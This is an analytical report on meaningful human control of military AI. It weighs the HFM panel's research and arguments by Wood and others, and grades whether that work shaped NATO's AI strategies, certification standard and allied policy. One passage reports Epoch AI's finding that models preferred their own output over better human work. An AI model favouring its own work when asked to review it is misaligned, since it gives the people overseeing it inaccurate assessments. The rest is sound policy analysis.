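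The same month, the research group Epoch AI published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch's own work. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its staff on any task. Epoch found that in research tasks the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a reason to be cautious about asking an AI to review its own recommendations.

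A commander would like something as dependable as Lean. The table lists some military judgments and the nearest available check.

| Judgment | Possible check | When the answer comes |
|---|---|---|
| A drone's route avoids closed airspace and leaves enough fuel | Recalculate it with separate software | Before take-off |
| An object is a tank | Look with another sensor | Sometimes before firing, sometimes only afterwards |
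| Approaching boats intend to attack | Warn them and watch what they do | Within minutes, if the ship has minutes |
| A strike will shorten the battle | Compare the forecast with events | Weeks later, and nobody knows what would have happened without the strike |
| The military advantage justifies the risk to civilians | Have commanders and lawyers examine the reasoning | Possibly never, since they may still disagree |

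Only the route can be checked much as Lean checks a proof, and even that check is incomplete. Lean confirms that a proof is valid, but people must still make sure it proves the statement they care about. Software can likewise confirm that a route avoids every hospital on the map, but it can't confirm that the map shows every hospital. A local liaison officer who knows about a new clinic can correct the map without being good at planning routes.

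### What should people keep control of?

Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, would let AI make routine low-risk decisions alone and require human supervision for moderate risks. For high-risk uses such as autonomous weapons, they would keep the operator's veto, with AI serving only as support and a person making the final decision. They recognise that people may rely on AI too much once it is more accurate than human experience. The override model adds the opposite danger, that people will rely on AI too little, and sorting tasks by risk doesn't reduce that danger.

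The best case for a veto is that the operator may know something the AI does not. An officer who has just heard on the radio that an aid convoy took a wrong turn should be able to stop an attack on it, even if the classifier is better at recognising trucks. An armed force could require officers to give a reason of this kind before they override the AI, which should reduce wrong overrides. It would also prevent an officer from acting on a correct hunch, so the rule makes more sense for missile defence, where hesitation can be fatal, than for an air strike that can wait an hour.

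Certifying the human-machine team, as Cummings proposed in Berlin, would at least show whether the operator helps, provided that testers also measured the AI alone. If the team passed but the AI alone did better, the ministry would have to justify keeping the operator. But testers need cases with known answers, which they have for recognising tanks but not for judging whether a strike is worth the risk to civilians. The certificate would also apply only to conditions like those in the test, so it would have to include restrictions on use.

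Another option is for people to control the AI's goals and limits and let it choose individual acts. Schraagen (2024), in a publication from the Dutch institute TNO, argues that machines never have full autonomy, only "bounded autonomy", and that the bounds make meaningful human control possible. Flemisch and colleagues draw a similar lesson from horses, which people have ridden for about 5,000 years despite being weaker and slower. Riders and horses can share control or pass it back and forth, and a rider can choose the destination while the horse finds its footing. Flemisch and colleagues also note that people do not ride tigers and that even zebras are much harder to tame than horses, so control depends on choosing an animal that will cooperate.

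The comparison to a rider and horse works well for a drone that flies better than its operator, but less well for an AI that plans better than its commander, because a rider usually understands the journey better than the horse does. A commander can still set limits on area, time and ammunition without being able to follow the AI's reasoning. Setting a goal is riskier, because an AI told to stop supplies from crossing a river might propose a plan that no one on the staff had thought of, and the staff would have to judge its side effects without the AI's ability to foresee them.

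Amoroso treats control as a moral and legal requirement, so showing that an operator lowers accuracy does not refute it. But in the model, keeping the operator with the best AI in the example raises wrong decisions from two in 100 to 5.7, and some of the extra ones may kill civilians. A defender of the requirement could reply that accuracy presupposes a correct answer, and that the question of whether to take a life doesn't have one. This is convincing for the last row of the table but not for the second, because the question of whether an object is a tank does have a correct answer.

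One compromise is to let the AI identify the tank and have a person decide whether to attack it. Some evidence supports dividing work this way. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2026 that human-AI pairs did better, relative to the better partner working alone, when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. They treat this as a hypothesis because the studies also differed in other ways. The person's moral decision would also be only as well informed as the AI's identification. Someone who cannot judge the identification should at least know how often the AI misidentifies targets and decide whether that error rate is acceptable.

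### Wood: a weapon as an extension of the will

Nathan Wood, of Hamburg University of Technology, goes furthest in separating control from supervision. In *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (2026, first published in November 2025), he argues that a weapon can be under meaningful human control even if no one can watch it or call it back. In his view, machines execute processes that people set in motion and do not decide anything themselves. He borrows a distinction between the "policy loop", where people set the rules, and the "firing loop", where the weapon carries them out, and holds that people have to be only in the policy loop.

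Wood's main example is an anti-tank weapon that finds its targets by radar, sound and ground vibration. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. A competent user therefore keeps it away from farms and building sites, or sends it out at night when farmers are at home. The user can also set it to switch itself off after an hour, require more of its sensors to confirm a target before it fires, or load a list of markings that identify what it must not attack. If it hits a bulldozer anyway, Wood thinks the user was still in control because they knew the risk and took it, just as a soldier who throws a grenade into a building controls it without knowing exactly who is inside.

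Wood calls a weapon used like this "will-extending". He contrasts it with "will-offloading" systems, and his main example of these is decision-support software. The software gives its recommendation first, which influences everything the officer thinks afterwards. An officer who defers to it has stopped making moral choices, even though nothing happens without the officer's approval. An autonomous weapon may therefore be safer than a system that recommends actions, although the recommendation is usually considered safer because a person approves it.

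He assumes that users are competent and acting in good faith, and he excludes weapons that keep learning in the field. He also says his argument is not a case for using autonomous weapons, since there may be other objections to them.

Human Rights Watch, like Article 36, wants people to control individual attacks. Wood replies that this requirement would outlaw missile defences that have been in use for decades. He adds that an "attack" in international law can be an operation larger than a single strike. His reply is a good answer to a rule without exceptions, but not to Amoroso and Tamburrini's scale, which makes an exception for defence against incoming shells.

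His idea of control also requires too little. He says that someone who fires blindly into the air still has meaningful control of the gun and is using it negligently. Under the panel's 2019 definition, control includes the ability to prevent unwanted effects, and the shooter can't prevent a bullet from hitting a passer-by.

The anti-tank weapon is an easy case because it does one thing and its user knows which objects it is likely to confuse. Wood requires users to be able to foresee reasonably well what a system will do, which becomes difficult when the system is more competent than its user. His argument is therefore much stronger for a narrow weapon with tight limits than for an AI that devises its own plans. His two kinds of system are also hard to separate in practice. An officer may send the weapon to a particular valley because decision-support software ranked that valley first, in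 which case the weapon carries out a decision the officer had already handed to the software.

### What survives of NATO's approach

In its summary of the 2024 symposium, NATO STO asks that human judgment "remains central to military operations". A central role for human judgment is easier to defend in deciding what an operation should achieve and what harm is acceptable than in determining what a sensor has detected.

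Much of what HFM-330 calls prior control does not require an operator more competent than the AI. Planners can confine a weapon to an area, fit it with a timer and limit its ammunition. A ministry can name the people who answer for it, and a unit can hold a debrief. Operators less competent than the AI can also influence it in real time, provided that stopping it is safe. For example, an operator may have to halt an attack because of a ceasefire, which does not require recognising tanks better than the AI does. If the AI acts too fast for anyone to intervene, even a highly competent operator cannot influence it in real time.

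Other parts depend heavily on the operator's judgment. Trust calibration, in the sense of knowing which answers to reject, requires some ability to recognise wrong ones. An operator who can't judge an answer may not be able to judge the explanation for it either. Goal-based control and human-machine teaming require people to predict an AI's choices or to have good grounds for trusting them. Miller's ethical neglect tolerance indicates how soon a person should check the system again, but checking more often will make the results worse if that person adds more errors than they remove.

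The 2019 definition could cover an AI more competent than its operator if "informed choice" applied to the decision to rely on the AI. A patient who knows a surgeon's record and the risks can make an informed choice of surgeon without being able to judge each cut. Unlike the patient, an officer whose headquarters requires the software cannot refuse it, so a commander who has seen the test results and is free to refuse the system would have to make the informed choice earlier.

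## Influence on NATO policy and doctrine

The HFM panel doesn't write the rules that determine whether a commander may refuse unreliable software. STO reports are advice that NATO and its member states can ignore, so the panel influences policy only when officials elsewhere decide to use its work.

Evidence that a NATO policy document drew on the research can be a citation, a shared author, the same distinctive wording or a requirement that follows from one of the findings. For example, the panel's 2019 definition refers to "informed choices in sufficient time". If a NATO standard required the same for every drone operator, the link would be hard to dispute. A standard's publication a year after a panel report would not by itself be evidence of influence, because many other people were writing about military AI at the time.

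The Berlin workshop can't have shaped NATO's first AI strategy, because it opened three days after the meeting of 21 and 22 October 2021 at which defence ministers endorsed the strategy. The 2019 exploratory team could have influenced it.

### How advice becomes a rule

NATO makes policy by consensus, so any of the 32 allies can block a text. National representatives negotiate the text, and ministers or heads of government then endorse it. *Innovation and technology*, an official NATO guide, names the Digital Policy Committee as the lead committee for AI.

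NATO publishes its doctrine, the agreed principles for how allied forces fight, in allied joint publications. One nation or command usually drafts a publication, and the others comment until they agree. Standards cover equipment and procedures. Each nation decides whether to ratify a standard and may attach reservations.

If a researcher showed that operators need ten seconds to veto an attack, someone on a committee would still have to propose a ten-second minimum for the finding to have any effect. Other nations would have to accept the minimum even if their own weapons failed to meet it, and ministries would then have to write it into contracts. The finding could be dropped at any of these steps even if nobody disputed it.

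### The six principles of 2021

In the 2021 strategy, allies committed to six principles of responsible use. The table lists the commitments from NATO's published summary, each with a question about human control that it leaves open.

| Principle | Commitment | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness | Develop and use AI in line with national and international law | Does the operator have time to make a legal judgment? |
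| Responsibility and accountability | Use appropriate judgment and care, with clear human responsibility | Who is responsible, and what is appropriate? |
| Explainability and traceability | Make AI appropriately understandable and open to review | Understandable to an engineer, or to an operator under fire? |
| Reliability | Define each use and test the system within it | Do the tests include the operator? |
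| Governability | Allow appropriate human-machine interaction, and be able to switch off a misbehaving system | How quickly can a person step in? |
| Bias mitigation | Minimise unintended bias in AI and its data | Does this cover operators who trust the machine too much? |

The phrase "meaningful human control" does not appear in the summary. The principle of governability comes closest, but a system could satisfy it and still fail the panel's definition. For example, a gun with a reliable off switch is governable, but if its operator has only two seconds to use the switch, the operator lacks the time that the definition requires. The principle also mentions switching off systems only when they show unintended behaviour, but an operator may need to stop a system that is working as intended, for instance because a ceasefire has begun.

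Much of NATO's wording can be traced more clearly to the Pentagon than to the panel. In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles, which require its AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Both texts call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and for "the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences". NATO says it drew on work in international forums and on allies' approaches, and such close matches are good evidence that the American approach was one of them.

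The Pentagon had based its principles on a proposal made less than four months earlier by the Defense Innovation Board, a group of outside advisers. Advice can evidently reach NATO policy within two years if a powerful ally adopts it first.

### The 2024 revision and what followed

NATO revised the strategy in July 2024 to take account of generative AI and other advances. It released only a summary at the time, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024). The summary keeps the six principles and again omits the term "meaningful human control", but it lists "accountability in human-machine teaming" among the issues that deserve attention. This is close to the panel's interests, but many armed forces and companies were already using the term "human-machine teaming", so its appearance in the summary doesn't show where NATO got the idea.

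In the revision, NATO also promised standards, assessment templates and the main elements of an alliance-wide system for testing AI. Test centres would be a good place to apply the panel's work, because evaluators could check whether operators catch a weapon's errors as well as whether the weapon hits its target. NATO's range for uncrewed systems in Latvia began its first testing campaign in March 2026, but NATO's brief account of it does not cover human control.

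As of 30 November 2026, NATO's public timeline showed no newer AI strategy. NATO's leaders had turned to buying technology faster. Under the Rapid Adoption Action Plan of 2025, allies aim to bring new products into their armed forces within 24 months. At their 2026 summit in Ankara, they announced more than $40 billion over five years for defences against drones, and set a goal of having five times as many drone operators by the end of 2027.

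A task group usually takes three years, so if it began studying a product on the day an ally decided to buy it, the product could be in service a year before the group reported. The panel would probably have more influence if it prepared general requirements and tests in advance.

### Why allies differ over the phrase

The United States refers to human judgment instead of human control, and kept that wording when it revised its directive on autonomous weapons in 2023. American diplomats have argued that people can use a weapon responsibly without controlling it after launch, as with a fire-and-forget missile. They judge responsible use by whether the weapon carries out the commander's intention.

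Britain prefers "context-appropriate human involvement". Its defence ministry has given the example of a ship whose defences may have to fire at hypersonic missiles faster than a person can react. The Dutch government has supported "meaningful human control" since 2016, but allows people to exercise much of it during planning.

All three governments could therefore accept a naval gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles. The wording matters more for what they might have to accept later. "Control" suggests that a person can still change the outcome after launch, whereas "judgment" can be exercised entirely beforehand, and campaigners for a treaty could hold NATO to the stricter meaning if it used "control". Since NATO needs consensus, its drafters had good reason to choose words like "appropriate", which each ally can interpret differently.

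Agreement on anything stricter may now be harder. According to the International Centre for Defence and Security's policy brief *Europeanising NATO* (2026), the second Trump administration has cast aside many of the concerns behind NATO's AI strategy because of competition with China. In the brief's account, the Pentagon prioritises speed, while Europeans focus on introducing AI safely and accountably.

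Europeans had assumed that AI-enabled weapons they bought from the United States would comply with the shared principles. If they can't rely on that, a European ministry will need its own way to test whether its operators can control an American weapon. The panel's proposed measures could then become more useful to individual nations, even as NATO-wide agreement on them becomes less likely.

### The Review Board's certification standard

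In October 2022, ministers endorsed a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, with one nominee from each nation, to put the principles into practice. The board started work on a certification standard in February 2023 and expected to finish by the end of the year, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (2023). NATO's November 2026 timeline lists the start of this work but not its completion.

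NATO describes the planned certificate as a "process standard", which would set out the steps a project must take rather than the result it must achieve. For example, a team building targeting software could pass by interviewing its users, recording the risks and reviewing the display, even if officers then missed half of the software's errors.

NATO project leaders are to assess their own compliance with the principles periodically. Allies may use the board's tools in national projects but don't have to. The board must avoid raising "unnecessary barriers" to adopting AI quickly, a requirement that would make it harder to insist on long trials with operators.

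HFM-330's draft requirements could make the standard more demanding, since each has a blank for a measurable threshold. The board plans to take contributions from other parts of NATO, so the panel could contribute. But the board's published plans mention neither the panel nor its definition.

In one recent case, policy clearly influenced research. *Encoded Bias*, McDermid's 2026 commentary for the NATO Association of Canada, describes an STO paper that proposes a framework for assessing AI systems against the six principles, which NATO had already written. McDermid adds that NATO still has no overarching standard for monitoring whether bias mitigation works.

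### What became of the Berlin workshop

The NATO Science and Technology Organization's *2021 Highlights* has a passage on the "exploitation and impact" of the Berlin workshop, HFM-322. It reports that the evaluator thought the workshop very successful because the organisers had interviewed many experts in a short time, covered a wide range of topics and summarised them in sketches and readable synopses. The passage does not name any command, committee or ministry that used the results.

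The workshop's organisers had wanted practical guidelines to inform future NATO actions. They concluded only that the findings would inform the STO's own activities, and they planned for HFM-330 to take up three of the workshop's six themes. This documents only the influence of one research group on another.

According to the same entry, the work grew out of a 2017 STO meeting on autonomous systems. The evaluation of that meeting predicted that "meaningful human control" would be mandatory in many or most cases. The researchers were preparing for a policy they expected others to make. Neither of NATO's published strategy summaries contains such a mandate.

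IST-157, a group under a different STO panel, had closer ties to NATO's commands. It studied human considerations in AI for command and control, and one of its two leaders came from Allied Command Transformation. According to NATO C2COE's *Human in the loop Considerations for Artificial Intelligence C2* (2020), two specialists from NATO's Command and Control Centre of Excellence had also worked with the group since 2017. The centre's leaflet and the STO's report contain the same call for a common standard to describe the roles of the operator and the machine.

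Shared staff and wording are strong evidence of a link between the STO and the command. But IST-157 only coordinated its work with the HFM panel, so the panel can't take much credit for it. The group's planned trial in a major exercise also did not take place, because the exercise was cancelled due to the pandemic.

The *NATO Chief Scientist Report* on AI presented a decade of STO research, including work on "human-machine symbiosis", to a wider NATO audience and was intended to guide the alliance and its members. It refers to NATO's 2021 AI strategy as already published, so it came too late to influence that strategy. The report shows that the STO tried to reach policymakers, but not that they acted on the research.

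### The centres of excellence

NATO's centres of excellence train officers, study military problems and help draft doctrine, but they can't approve it. Nations fund and staff the centres. Two have recently published work on human control: the command-and-control centre (C2COE) in Utrecht and the Joint Air Power Competence Centre (JAPCC) in Kalkar, Germany.

In August 2025 the Utrecht centre published *Human Oversight in AI-Driven Defence* by Scherrenburg, a Dutch reservist and engineer. The paper recommends using AI for predictable work with a lot of data and leaving strategic, ethical and crisis decisions to people, along with the final decision on lethal force. It cites NATO's 2024 strategy and two STO papers, but none of the HFM panel's reports on human control. One of the STO papers, on AI that adapts to the decision-maker, is by Karel van den Bosch of TNO, who later worked with van Diggelen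 on designing for meaningful human control. The panel's ideas could have spread through such contacts, but van den Bosch presented that paper at another panel's meeting.

The two centres then worked together on human-machine teaming. In *Finding Pathways for Human-Machine Teaming in Command and Control* (November 2025), Saylam, Bakx and colleagues offered practical suggestions but deliberately did not provide a blueprint. JAPCC's *Advancing Human–Machine Teaming* (2025) presents the study as a contribution to Cross-Domain Command, NATO's concept for commanding multi-domain operations.

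NATO C2COE's *Finding Pathways for Human-Machine Teaming in Command and Control at operational level*, an account of a workshop on the study, lists its seven recommendations. Commands should build teaming into the whole socio-technical system and let roles and authority shift where appropriate. They should teach staff to challenge the machine, train in realistic conditions and maintain skills that automation erodes. People and machines should learn from each other, but regular outside checks should keep their reasoning from becoming too similar.

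The outside checks matter because software that has learned what a commander likes will tend to recommend it. Shifting authority also makes it harder to name in advance the person who can stop an attack.

Workshop participants wanted commands to try out teaming in wargames. They also suggested starting immediately and learning on the job, which works only if people find out when the machine was wrong. They also asked what exactly humans can do better than machines. *Towards Improved Pathways for Human–Machine Teaming in Command and Control* (2026), a follow-up article, stresses culture, an understanding of the whole system, trust and training. None of this advice yet includes a pass mark against which a command could test its teaming.

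The study's abstract mentions socio-technical systems theory, lessons from aviation, Project Maven, Ukraine's Delta command system and interviews with the Utrecht centre's experts, but none of the HFM panel's groups. The workshop account recommends "learning design patterns". TNO researchers had published patterns for human-AI co-learning in 2022, so the similar wording makes influence plausible. The word "socio-technical" is much weaker evidence, because researchers have used it since the 1950s.

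The clearest use of the panel's central term is in the air power centre's *The JAPCC AI Handbook* (Chochtoulas and Nayyar, 2026), which includes "meaningful human control" among the ethical considerations for commanders. Its summary gives no source for the term, which could equally have come from diplomats or campaigners. The handbook also describes military AI as overwhelmingly "narrow", meaning built for one task. That description is already dated, since NATO's Maven system can now run general-purpose models.

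### National policy and joint doctrine

Britain set its policy on human involvement in 2022, after the exploratory team but more than three years before HFM-330's report. British government researchers later used the policy and HFM-330's work in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, which also cites earlier NATO research on human control. The defence ministry sponsored their research, but the paper says it should not be taken as current or future policy.

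The UK Ministry of Defence also has senior officers responsible for AI governance, and its *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) outlines their work. They would be natural users of HFM-330's draft requirements. If their guidance cited one of these requirements, it would document a link that is now only plausible.

The Dutch government took up "meaningful human control" after an advisory report in 2015, four years before the panel's exploratory team wrote its definition. Van Diggelen later co-led the Berlin workshop, so Dutch policy is more likely to have encouraged the research than the reverse. The research may since have influenced Dutch projects, because the defence ministry took part in the robot-dog study, which produced requirements for future robots.

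No known allied joint publication cites the panel's work on human control or uses its definition. Scherrenburg writes that doctrine keeps people "in the loop" for most activities, but gives no source. He discusses AJP-01, NATO's main doctrine publication, which encourages commanders to let subordinates decide how to carry out the commander's intent. He suggests that AI could help more people take part in decisions, but this is his own extension of the doctrine.

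### Grading the links

The table grades each link by the evidence in public documents.

| Possible user of the panel's work | Evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 AI strategy | No citation or distinctive wording; close matches with the Pentagon's principles | Absent |
| 2024 AI strategy | Mentions human-machine teaming, a widely used term | Plausible, but weak |
| Review Board's standard | NATO bodies can contribute; no published standard | Absent so far |
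| HFM-330 | Planned follow-up to the Berlin workshop | Documented, within the STO |
| Scherrenburg's paper | Cites STO research, but none of the panel's reports on human control | Absent |
| Centres' teaming study | Similar ideas and terms | Plausible |
| JAPCC handbook | Uses "meaningful human control" without a source | Plausible |
| British policy | Government researchers used HFM-330's work, but after the policy | Plausible for later guidance |
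| Dutch policy | Adopted the term before the panel did | Absent for the term; plausible for later projects |
| Allied joint publications | No known citation or shared definition | Absent |

The best argument for the panel's influence is that experts carry ideas from one job to another without citing their source. Mark Draper of the US Air Force Research Laboratory led the Berlin workshop with van Diggelen, and a German general, Gäbelein, gave one of its keynotes. People like them advise ministries and commands in person. Policy documents seldom cite research, so a missing citation is weak evidence against influence. A published summary may also omit details that the full strategy contains. HFM-330's report came out after both AI strategies, so officials have had little time to use it.

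Shared experts and terms would be stronger evidence of the panel's influence if NATO's texts contained something that only the panel's work could explain. The six principles are too general to provide such evidence. "Appropriate human-machine interaction" could describe an officer who has ten minutes and independent evidence, or one who has two seconds to press a button. The panel's most useful addition was to insist on enough time for an informed choice, but neither of NATO's published summaries mentions this requirement.

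One ally could correct that without waiting for the other 31. A navy buying armed boats could write HFM-330's draft time requirement into the contract, set the time limit based on trials with its own crews, and refuse delivery if the crews could not stop an attack within that limit.
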